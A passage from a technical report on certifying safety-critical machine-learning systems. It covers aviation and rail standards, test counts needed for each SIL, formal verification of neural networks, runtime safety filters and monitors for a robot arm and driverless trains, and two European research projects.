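Industry is preparing its own standard through a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards. The committee has worked on AI since 2019. Its slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe the standard as guidelines for developing and assuring aeronautical systems that use machine learning. The draft was open for comment from August to mid-September 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), and the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026.

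It is unclear whether the committee met that date, and EASA's September overview does not mention the standard. EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives June 2027 as the target for two further reports, one with supporting information and one on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Once published, the standard would be one way for a developer to satisfy an aviation authority, but only if the authority accepts it.

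EUROCAE describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other avionics software. A network with frozen weights is hard to predict, as this description suggests, but its outputs are repeatable.

### Rail: "not recommended" at every level

The railway software standard EN 50716 (CENELEC, *Railway Applications*, 2023) rates "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" as "not recommended" from SIL 1 to SIL 4 in its table of software architecture techniques. It makes no recommendation for software below SIL 1. The wording is broader than the disputed entry in IEC 61508, which mentions only AI for fault correction, so a developer cannot argue that a trained network falls outside the EN 50716 entry.

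As in IEC 61508, developers may use a "not recommended" technique if they give reasons, which this standard requires in the quality assurance plan. If they choose one of the standard's approved combinations of techniques, the assessor must accept the choice and checks only whether they applied it correctly. With any other combination, the assessor "may" accept the justification, so a developer using a neural network depends on the assessor's judgement.

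The standard does not require explainability, but CENELEC highly recommends the older, related idea of "analysable programs" at every SIL. These have small components with few paths and the simplest possible relation between inputs and outputs. CENELEC also makes traceability mandatory at SIL 3 and SIL 4. Both help the people who check the software, but train drivers never see the result.

An informative annex describes four challenges that machine learning has to overcome:

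- The training data must be complete and accurate enough that a situation missing from them is unlikely to occur in service.
- Developers cannot tell how much of a trained network their tests cover, or fill the gap with static analysis.
- Someone has to check that the network learned the right function, although nobody specified all of it beforehand.
- Small changes to an image can change the result completely, partly because networks learn correlations and not causes.

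A good explanation method could help with the last three, for instance by showing that a network recognises a signal by its background. It could help far less with the first. A train's obstacle detector might have a clear internal rule for every object in its training images and still fail to detect a fallen tree if none of those images contained one.

According to the annex, it is doubtful that existing techniques, or those under development, can solve these problems, and no generally recognised good practice has emerged. One of the annex's premises is that the structure of trained software is not visible or analysable. Research since 2023 has weakened this premise, because researchers can now describe many neurons in some networks. Nobody has yet turned such descriptions into a coverage measure that a railway assessor could use.

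A draft amendment from April 2026 would not change the rating. According to its foreword in CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), it adds guidance on AI tools, including generative AI, but no new technical requirements. The committee plans to state that the table mainly concerns the architecture of safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools, according to CENELEC's *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026). An engineer could then use AI more easily to help write tests for an obstacle detector than to detect the obstacle. CENELEC lists April 2027 as the publication date.

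### Why an operator's explanation gives an assessor little

Cima and colleagues used the example of a camera-based system for detecting other aircraft. Marking each detected aircraft on the pilot's display, with its distance and a confidence level, would be a useful operational explanation because the pilot could look in the right direction and check.

Suppose that 1,000 aircraft come close enough to matter in a year and the network misses ten. The pilots see 990 marked aircraft, each with an explanation, and nothing for the other ten. An assessor could not calculate the 1% miss rate from all 990 explanations. The assessor would need a separate record of which aircraft were there, for example from radar, and could then calculate the rate without the explanations.

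A false alarm, by contrast, shows the pilot something to question. If the system marks a cloud as an aircraft, the pilot sees the cloud, and the developer may learn of the mistake. Explanations for operators therefore tend to reveal false alarms more readily than missed dangers, although for the robot stop the hazardous error is missing a person.

Time also limits what an operator can do with an explanation. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly. In the robot cell, the arm has to stop within half a second of detection, so nobody can read an explanation and correct the network before the arm reaches a person. The operator can use it only afterwards, to decide whether to restart the arm.

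A persuasive display may reduce safety. EASA warns that operators can trust a system's outputs too much or too little. If the robot's screen outlines every worker it detects, people may assume that it detects everyone and step into the zone without checking that the arm has slowed. The assessor should examine the display for this effect when reviewing the human-factors evidence, and ask for the miss rate separately.

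## Can a network be accepted on tests, proofs and monitors instead?

An assessor can ask for a network's miss rate without asking anyone to justify its weights or explain its outputs. If the network is meant to stop a robot arm when someone enters its zone, engineers can measure the miss rate by having people walk in and counting how often the arm keeps moving. This is difficult at a high safety integrity level (SIL) because the test needs so many people.

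### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose the network misses a person with probability *p* each time someone enters. The probability that *n* independent entries all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than *p*, the engineers need so many entries that a network with that rate would get through them without a miss at most 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

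The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* for small *p*. A failure probability of 10⁻³ therefore takes about 3,000 trials. For a failure rate per hour, the same argument gives the number of test hours as 3 divided by the rate, so 10⁻⁷ per hour takes 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years. The table uses this calculation for the least demanding figure in each SIL band.

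| Level | Low demand: trials without a failure | High or continuous demand: hours without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 300 million (34,000 years) |

Engineers could stage 3,000 demands in a few weeks, but the robot stop belongs in the right-hand column, so a thousand identical robot cells would have to run day and night for 3.4 years. At ten entries an hour per cell, that is 300 million entries. If the network missed one person, the required total would rise from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*. If the developers retrained the network to correct the fault, its weights would change and they would have to start counting again.

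A larger test can tolerate some failures. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, use the example of a network that must be shown, with 99.99% confidence, to miss at most 0.2% of stop signs. In a test on 100,000 images of stop signs, it can miss up to 148. If it misses none, about 4,600 images are enough.

### What the count assumes

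The trials have to be independent. A camera that takes ten frames a second produces about 20 images of a person who crosses the zone in two seconds. A network that misses the person in one frame will probably miss them in the next, so the 20 images are closer to one trial than to 20. Sending the same ten employees through the zone 300 times each does not give 3,000 independent trials either.

The trials must also resemble real use. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write the probability of failure on demand as a sum over all inputs *x*:

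failure probability = Σ *e*(*x*) × *O*(*x*)

Here *e*(*x*) is 1 if the network is wrong about *x* and 0 if it is right, and *O*(*x*) is the probability that *x* occurs in operation. Suppose the network misses one person in a million in daylight and one in a thousand under dim lamps, and 1% of entries happen under dim lamps. Its overall miss rate is about 11 in a million, but testing only in daylight would give an estimate of one in a million.

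TR 5469 recommends testing rare, dangerous situations more often than they occur in practice. This finds faults sooner, but the engineers must then weight the results by *O*(*x*) before quoting a failure rate.

Some inputs will fall outside anything the developers tested. Kläs and colleagues assume the worst and count every such input as a failure. If a share *q* of inputs is out of scope, then

total failure probability ≤ *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*

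In the stop-sign example, *q* covers cars that cross into France and signs with a new design. With *q* = 0.0005, the allowance for ordinary misses falls from 0.002 to about 0.0015. This correction is tolerable at 0.2%, but it is a serious problem at SIL 3, where the robot stop is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. If one entry in a million is out of scope, the bound is already a hundred times too high, and no test result can lower it.

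Simulation can supply the numbers, and TR 5469 recommends it for situations that are too dangerous or expensive to stage. It also says developers have to validate the simulator. For the robot stop, they would have to show that the simulator produces the rare combinations of light, clothing and posture that cause misses, and they may not know what those combinations are.

Statistical testing requires little determinism. If rounding differences sometimes push a score below the threshold, the resulting misses count towards the measured rate. But the tests must use the same weights, software and hardware as the product. Explanations can suggest where to look for misses, but they do not reduce the number of trials needed.

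### Error estimates for a train's obstacle detector

Researchers at the University of Bremen have applied these ideas to driverless freight trains, which need cameras to detect obstacles on the track. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, accept that such a network may miss about 4% of obstacles. They want to know the miss rate to within 0.1 percentage points, with 99.9% confidence, and calculate that this takes about 370,000 images. The usual formula for sample size agrees:

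*n* = *z*² *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*² = 3.09² × 0.04 × 0.96 / 0.001² ≈ 370,000

where *m* is the margin of error and *z* depends on the confidence level. This is far more than 3/*p*, which would be 75, because the researchers want to measure a substantial error rate precisely.

They consider it very hard to argue that randomly chosen images are representative, since testing with them ignores what happens inside the network. Their second method therefore analyses the network's layers and sorts images into classes that the network treats as equivalent. Testing continues until it has covered every class several times.

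The researchers illustrate this with ten types of obstacle, at most two of them on the track at once, which makes 55 combinations. For each combination, they assume three classes of missed obstacles and three of false alarms, or 330 classes in all, each containing about 0.012% of images. It takes 52,617 random images on average to hit every class at least once. In their simulations, 90,000 were always enough, and five such batches make 450,000 images.

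An undiscovered class could still exist, but by the paper's estimate it would contain at most one image in 100,000. All of these inputs are invented, because no public data set of real obstacles on railway tracks existed at the time. The calculation therefore shows how much work such a test would take, but does not measure any network's performance.

A 4% miss rate is hopeless for SIL 3 on its own. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, propose to reduce it through redundancy. Each module has two channels, for example one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel does. The train has three modules and brakes as soon as they disagree. All six channels must therefore miss an obstacle before the train runs into it. If the train meets an obstacle or poor visibility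 twice a day, and the channels fail independently, the rate of dangerous failures is

2/24 × (0.04²)³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

The target is 10⁻⁷, so the design seems to be about 300 times better than necessary.

This result depends on the channels missing obstacles independently. If 1% of the obstacles one channel misses are so hard to see that all the others miss them too, the rate is at least 2/24 × 0.04 × 0.01, or 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is more than 300 times the target. To meet the target, the shared misses would have to stay below about 0.003% of each channel's misses. The developers could avoid assuming independence by testing the complete system, but they would need about 2.5 million encounters with obstacles without a miss.

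Gleirscher and colleagues propose using an explanation method to check whether the two channels are independent. This would be a rare instance of an explanation supporting a number in the safety case. The method finds the pixels that each channel needed for its result, and a statistical test then checks whether the two sets are related. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because two good channels should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, and the test might reject them for that. Channels that rely on different pixels might also still miss the same obstacle, such as a grey boulder at dusk.

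The researchers also acknowledge that the railway standard EN 50129 allows this kind of redundancy argument only for random hardware faults. They would therefore base the certification partly on ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products.

### What a proof covers

In formal verification, engineers choose a set of inputs *X* and a set of acceptable outputs *Y*, and a tool tries to prove mathematically that every input in *X* gives an output in *Y*. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025) reviews the available methods for the European particle physics laboratory, where engineers are exploring networks for accelerators and industrial plant.

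One family of methods passes a whole range of inputs through the network, layer by layer. Take a tiny network with one input *x* between 0 and 2:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*), *h*₂ = max(0, *x* − 1), *y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

Suppose the engineers want to prove that *y* is never negative. The tool finds that *h*₁ lies between 0 and 2 and *h*₂ between 0 and 1, so *y* must lie between −1 and 2, which doesn't settle whether *y* can be negative. The range is too wide because the tool treats *h*₁ and *h*₂ as independent, although both depend on the same *x*.

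Splitting the inputs solves this. For *x* from 0 to 1, *h*₂ is always 0, so *y* lies between 0 and 1. For *x* from 1 to 2, *h*₁ is at least 1 and *h*₂ at most 1, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. Together, the two halves prove the claim. In a large network, the tool may need to split repeatedly, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

Some other tools turn the network into an optimisation problem, which is exact but scales poorly. Others search for a counterexample, which scales well but cannot prove that none exists. According to Fink and colleagues, the best tools in 2025 combined these approaches and had proved properties of networks with tens of thousands of units and inputs as large as photographs. That would be enough for a small camera network, but modern networks often have millions of units, and Bensalem and colleagues do not expect the traditional methods to scale to them.

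For images, the set *X* is a more serious limitation than the size of the network. Most tools take one image and prove that the result stays the same if each pixel changes slightly. If every pixel of the robot's 100 by 100 image may change by up to three brightness levels in either direction, the proof covers about 10⁸⁴⁵¹ images, nearly all of which would look like the original to a person. If the worker in the image takes one step to the left, many pixels change by far more, and the proof no longer applies. The engineers want to prove that the network recognises every image of a person, but nobody can write down the set of all such images.

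Proofs are more useful for controllers whose inputs are physical quantities. At CERN, engineers verified properties of a network that controls a cooling tower. One property was that the fan can reach a certain range of speeds, which they checked by giving a verification tool the opposite claim, that no input produces a speed in that range. A proof of this claim would mean the controller can never use those speeds, while a counterexample would be an input that produces one of them.

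Such a proof covers a single decision, but in a running plant the fan speed changes the temperature, which is the network's next input. Many tools can follow this loop only for a limited number of steps. Engineers can sometimes prove that a plant stays within safe limits forever, but to do so they must find a mathematical function that acts as a barrier around those limits. Fink and colleagues describe this as an active research problem for large networks.

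A proof also covers only what someone has specified. Fink and colleagues describe three stages: a safety engineer states the requirement, a control engineer turns it into quantities such as a maximum temperature, and a specialist translates these into logic. People from the three fields often misunderstand each other, so they may have to repeat the process several times. If nobody mentions that a temperature sensor can freeze, the proof will not cover that failure.

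Proofs require more determinism than tests do. The installed network must have exactly the weights used in the proof, and its rounding errors must stay within the limits the proof allows. Once the proof is finished, explanations of the network's outputs add nothing to it.

### Letting a monitor guarantee the stop

Neither tests nor proofs can show that the camera network meets SIL 3, so the remaining option is to have another function meet it. A runtime monitor is a separate function that checks a network's inputs or outputs during operation and can force a safe state. A "safety filter" is a monitor that leaves the network in control until the last moment at which a simple backup can still prevent harm.

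*Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a vehicle that approaches an obstacle at 6 metres per second. Its learned controller never brakes. The brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 6²/(2 × 5) = 3.6 metres to stop. The filter does nothing until the obstacle is 3.6 metres away and then brakes fully. Another version brakes earlier and less sharply.

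The robot cell can use the same idea. With the stopping time *t* = 0.1 + *v*(20 + *m*)/100 for speed *v* and load *m*, and the same walking speed and margin as before, the arm can still stop in time if the nearest object is at least

*d* = 1.6*t* + 0.4 = 0.56 + 0.016*v*(20 + *m*)

metres away. For an empty arm, that is 1.2 metres at full speed (2 metres per second), 0.88 metres at half speed and 0.72 metres at a quarter. The laser scanner measures the distance, a sensor measures the arm's speed, and a short program cuts the power if the distance is below *d*. The network watches the camera and chooses the speed. If it slows the arm to half speed when a worker approaches, the worker can pass at one metre without stopping production.

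The arm now stops in time even if the network is wrong, late or random, but a bad network causes needless stops. Only the scanner, speed sensor, program and power switch have to meet SIL 3, and engineers can develop all of them under the existing standard. Determinism, including a bounded execution time, is necessary only in these parts. Engineers do not need to explain the network, although explanations might help them reduce needless stops.

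Nesti and colleagues tested a similar arrangement on a small rover and on a pendulum that a motor keeps upright. In both, the backup prevented failures caused by the learned controller.

Hess and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs assume the filter has exact information about where the obstacles are and how the machine is moving, and that disturbances stay within known limits. Real sensors are noisy, one object can hide another, and brakes wear. Hess and colleagues also warn that certifying a filter for a complicated machine can take as much work as validating the controller it supervises.

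### When the monitor needs the same perception

The filter still stops the arm for pallets, and the manufacturer introduced the camera network to avoid those stops. To let the arm run past a pallet, the monitor would have to distinguish it from a person, which would require the same perception as the network. TR 5469 notes more generally that if limits are too tight, the system behaves like the limiter and the AI brings no benefit.

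Adding a second network as a monitor does not reduce the testing needed. Suppose the camera network misses one person in a thousand. For the two networks together to miss only one in 100 million, the monitor may overlook only one in 100,000 of the camera network's misses. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would need to test the monitor on 300,000 misses, and it would have to catch every one. Collecting that many misses would take 300 million entries, the same number needed to test a single network for SIL 3.

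Monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs have a similar weakness. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), neural networks are often too confident when they are wrong, so a low confidence score alone is a poor warning signal.

A more promising approach is to give the monitor a simpler task. In "certified control", the network has to submit evidence for its claim, and a small conventional program checks the evidence. In the robot cell, the network might report a pallet at a certain position. The checker would then look for a flat front of the right width in the scanner data and stop the arm if it found none. It only has to confirm one standardised object, not recognise people. But a poorly designed checker could still confirm the pallet when a worker is standing in front of it or sitting on it.

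Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, tried certified control on a simulated train in a shunting yard. A neural network detected the signals in real images of the track. The checker examined the outline of each detected signal and rejected detections it could not confirm. A separate "safety shield" used a map of the signals. It ignored detections in other places and stopped the train if the network found no signal where the map showed one. The researchers ran 500 simulations for each combination:

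| Safety shield | Checker | Runs without a dangerous situation | Distance travelled (model units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100% | 6.4 |
| No | Yes | 63.2% | 221.2 |
| Yes | No | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| Yes | Yes | 63.0% | 216.8 |

The perfect score in the first row is worthless, because the train stopped almost immediately at a signal that did not exist. Surprisingly, the last two rows show that adding the checker to the shield made the train less safe. The checker removed every false detection, but it also rejected many correct ones, including detections of stop signals. When the researchers exempted stop signals from the check, 80.4% of the runs were safe.

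For the robot, this means a checker may overrule the network when the network reports a pallet but never when it reports a person. Many monitors that improve accuracy on average would violate this rule.

Even the best moving train got into danger in 17% of the runs. In some of those runs, the network correctly detected a signal that allowed the train to proceed, but missed its later change to stop. The shield did not intervene because it only required the network to have found a signal there. The researchers conclude that the map is not enough protection against missed signals. A better shield could receive the signal's state by radio, but the train would then hardly need the camera to read signals.

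*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) also describes the limited performance of verifiable monitors as a major bottleneck. It lets the monitor use the network's outputs, which designers usually forbid, and derives conditions under which the safety guarantee still holds. This can make a monitor less restrictive, but the monitor still cannot rely on an unverified classification of an object as not a person.

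### SAFEXPLAIN and safe.trAIn

Two European projects have tried to combine such evidence into something an assessor could accept. SAFEXPLAIN covers cars, trains and spacecraft. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) describes two strands of work. The first develops traceable networks with explanations of whether a prediction can be trusted. The second develops architectures, or "safety patterns", for networks with different degrees of responsibility for safety. The project plan includes reviews by one partner's certification experts and by independent outsiders. BSC's description does not give their verdict.

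The safe.trAIn project developed AI-based obstacle detection for driverless regional trains. Lennart Kilian of Siemens Mobility presented its lessons in Munich in December 2025. According to the abstract in the Safety Critical Systems Club's *New Developments in Rail Safety Systems* (2025), the project compared several detectors, listed the safety concerns that AI raises and evaluated measures against them. It "demonstrated routes to a viable safety case", which does not mean that an assessor has accepted one.

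In its risk analysis, the project treated each obstacle as a demand and gave the detector a probability of failure on demand. According to the abstract, this led to controversy, which is unsurprising because the method assigns a failure rate to faults classed as systematic under the standards. The project also added system-level layers of protection around the detector. Kilian considers these layers important, although the project had evaluated them only to a limited extent.

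Kilian advises other developers to understand the system hands-on and keep the overall design from becoming too complex. The Bremen design would be hard to reconcile with that advice, because it uses six image channels and depends on an unproven assumption that they fail independently.
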